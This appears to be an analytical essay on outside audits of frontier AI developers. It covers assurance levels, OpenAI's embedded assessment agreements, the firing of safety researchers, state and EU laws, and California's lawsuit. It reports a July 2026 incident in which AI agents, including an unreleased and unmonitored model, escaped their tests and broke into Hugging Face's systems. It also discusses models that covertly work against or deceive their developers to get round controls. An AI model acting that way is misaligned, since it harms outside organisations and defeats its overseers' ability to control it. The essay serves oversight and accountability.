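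Reviews also have drawbacks. Reviewers may leak secrets, and a study the paper cites found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Small developers may be unable to afford a review. A wrong verdict could damage a careful company or make a careless one seem safe. Homewood and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems by borrowing methods from banking and other industries, such as logging every file a reviewer opens.

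By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews. Anthropic's review checks whether the company followed its procedures, so Anthropic could pass every year even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model. Companies have reason to commission compliance reviews first, because reviewers can complete them. An adequacy review requires agreement on how much protection is enough, and there is no such agreement yet for the most serious risks.

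### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

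In January 2026 the group considered AAL-1 the highest level of existing practice. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier systems, meaning those at most a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-2 audit uses more confidential information than an AAL-1 audit, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company's risks more broadly. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

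The top level is hard to reach because omissions are hard to detect. Suppose the developer shows Osei a log of every version of Larch trained on its main computing cluster. If the developer also trained a version on rented machines, that version will not appear, and nothing in the log will look wrong. To find it, Osei would have to account for all the computing power the developer had bought and find out what each part was used for. She would also need to know that the purchase records were complete.

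Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors examine the whole organisation, which looks wise after July 2026. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face's systems that month was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's products would have missed it. The group calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor judges a company's risk by examining only one part of it. They also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A report on Larch's filter would then expire on the day the developer altered the filter, even if the report stayed on the developer's website.

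The proposal would create a good deal of work for its own authors, though they did not each have to endorse every claim. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four groups that later signed agreements with OpenAI. The paper partly addresses this potential conflict of interest by calling for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

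### Six days at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, look into what its agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

According to METR's August 2026 report, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading for all six days would each have had to get through almost 3,900 a day. The investigators instead handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in the report have much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

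The study was the public's main independent source on how many agents took part and how badly they behaved, but Mother Jones concludes that it was incomplete, and the investigators themselves called it brief. A short investigation, like a monitor reading a model's reasoning, can show that something happened more easily than it can rule out anything else.

### The October dismissals

Tomek Korbak was a technical point of contact at OpenAI for the METR and Redwood researchers. In early October, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

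The three gave their accounts on X, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, presents them alongside the company's. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. According to Balesni, someone at the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked secrets, which he denies. The stated reason for firing Wang was that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

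OpenAI rejects this account and denies dismissing the three researchers for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside group. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, the company said the breach of trust was more serious than the researchers' open letter suggested. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside assessors. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no further details of what the three had done. METR declined to comment.

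Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can support outside scrutiny and also mishandle a document. But the dispute affects future assessments whichever side is right. Engineers at OpenAI now know that two people who worked on the July investigation lost their jobs, and that both attribute this to their contact with METR. An engineer who isn't sure which facts she may share is safest sharing none. Homewood and colleagues had listed self-censorship by employees among the obstacles to a good review. A company could reduce self-censorship by writing down beforehand what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

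California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives limited protection to employees who report dangers. It bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing severe risks who report a grave danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Those recipients do not include private assessors such as METR.

### The agreements of November 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* still described outside assessments mainly as tests of the company's models. Sam Altman promised something broader on 12 September 2026, saying that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

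| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
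| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and the models' raw chains of thought. They may also read many transcripts from earlier training runs and safety case documents. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and each team member needs its approval. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

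Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will get code, training data, reward records and partly trained versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unflattering. This promise is useful but hard to check, because an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't easily judge why it was withheld.

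Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI's staff find faults during training. thezvi compares this to contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If accurate, this suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but also that the two companies have been in commercial talks.

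Apollo may speak only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved, although it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo may publish what an approved employee says only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in what the agreement calls an attestation.

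Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in October. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish it if it found one. If the records for that weekend were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers would not learn that the missing information concerned a monitor.

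Critics think these limits go too far. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), another NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read employees' internal Slack messages. She argues that employees matter because they tell an assessor what the assessor has overlooked. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

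OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Some caution is reasonable, because the July incident began with an improperly sealed test environment, and giving a dozen visitors free use of a company's code and messages would create new ways for secrets to leak. But this risk justifies careful vetting and supervised rooms better than it justifies a list of employees whom assessors may interview, since an employee's opinion of a test is rarely a trade secret.

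The promise of "employee-like" access was imprecise because a researcher and a receptionist at OpenAI have very different access. METR offered a more useful version in October. According to Mother Jones, it wanted assessors to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI could have tested its agreements against that standard by comparing what one of its own alignment researchers can open with what METR can open.

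Under the rule about unreleased models, Transluce can't publish a finding that OpenAI's tests overlook deception in a model that only staff use. It can give the finding, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. Internal models are often the most capable and least protected, so the public will learn least about the models most likely to cause another accident in testing.

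How much this matters depends on the committee. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger oversight of OpenAI by the non-profit, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. The coalition finds this encouraging, but adds that nobody outside knows when or why the committee acted, and it sees the Hugging Face incident as a sign that oversight may be too weak. A committee that can delay a release is a real check, but outsiders would have more reason to rely on it if it published even just the number of warnings it had received and how many it had acted on.

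Several terms are better than earlier practice. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI granted and refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain its limits publicly. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution, all of which Brundage and colleagues had asked for in some form. These agreements seem to give assessors deeper access than AAL-1 does, but none comes close to the company-wide view that AAL-2 calls for.

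As thezvi notes, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four are studying models, tests or monitors. OpenAI has therefore arranged parts of an adequacy review but no compliance review, and the questions left over from 2026, such as what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, are outside the four groups' scope.

### What the laws require

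An assessor who finds a false claim can publish the finding if the contract allows, but can't punish anyone. Penalties require a law, and by late 2026 several laws referred to safety frameworks, as did one prominent voluntary agreement.

| Instrument | Main duties | If a company fails |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework and comply with it; explain important changes within 30 days; report critical incidents; make no materially false statement about compliance | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation, sought by the attorney general |
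| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish a framework and comply with it; report incidents within 72 hours | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
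| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework duties similar to California's | Action by the state |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea behind California's SB 53. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose their evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. New York and Illinois have followed the same approach. The federal government was still considering similar questions in November 2026.

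Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer in California that does so now breaks the law, but it still writes the framework itself. The attorney general has a case if Larch's developer promises to test twenty networks before each release and tests nineteen, but may have nothing to enforce if the developer promises only "appropriate testing". The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove the details that an assessor would want.

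It also does not count a false statement about compliance as a violation if the company made it in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception seems fair to a developer who misreads a test result. The exception is more troubling when a company writes an unclear sentence and then reads it in its own favour, because an unclear sentence usually has more than one reasonable meaning.

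The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether July's events qualified. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A definition that clearly covered an escape from a sandbox would make this easier.

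The penalties in the American laws are small for a leading developer. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European rule allows much larger fines, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. A state could count many violations separately, though, and a finding of dishonesty might do more damage than the fine. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under this rule only since August 2026.

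The laws also differ on assessors. A developer covered by SB 53 must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable assessor can be found. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

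In the White House Accord, six companies agreed to bring in an outside auditor, which is more than SB 53 requires of them, but no court can enforce the agreement. In the announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping that promise. The claim is plausible as far as independent assessment goes. But the promise is weak because it doesn't define the question an auditor must answer, so an assessment of one training run and an audit of a whole company would both seem to count.

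Whoever enforces these rules will draw on a small pool of experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, one Anthropic, and one OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but with so few experts, a waiting period between jobs would be hard to impose. If auditors had to wait two years before joining a regulator, the regulator might have nobody to hire.

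### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court and alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests of increasingly powerful models. He also alleges that it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it ran the tests under strict controls and constant oversight. No court has yet tested these allegations.

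The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. That number is hard to interpret because a company will find more incidents if it searches its records, and KJZZ reported in October that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected.

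OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with misbehaving models. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. The point about other laboratories may bear on how much care was reasonable, but it is less relevant to whether OpenAI told the public the truth about its own tests.

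The two reports name the same legal grounds, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than language models. Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53 or one that relies on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A public nuisance is a condition that endangers or obstructs the community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

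These grounds may suit the state better than the new law would. To win under SB 53, Bonta might have to prove what OpenAI's framework required during a test, and the July models had already shown how much of that text is open to argument. A claim about fraudulent practices can rest on any public assurance OpenAI made. The court would compare what the company said about its oversight with what it was doing at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist has already publicly acknowledged that no monitoring was running on the unreleased model. The state would still have to show which assurances the company gave, and that they were likely to mislead people.

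A lawsuit has a major advantage over a voluntary assessment because a court can order OpenAI to produce a document. If the company refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce can only report the refusal. Bonta had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, and his office says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its cooperation, but a judge can review the questions and answers and decide which account is accurate.

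Courts are slow, though, and they act after the harm is done. A ruling on the tests of July 2026 may come after OpenAI has replaced every model involved, and the judge will depend on experts hired by each side, who will probably disagree about what a careful developer would have done. But lawyers for the state could question under oath the engineers who ran those tests, including any who are not on an assessor's approved list.
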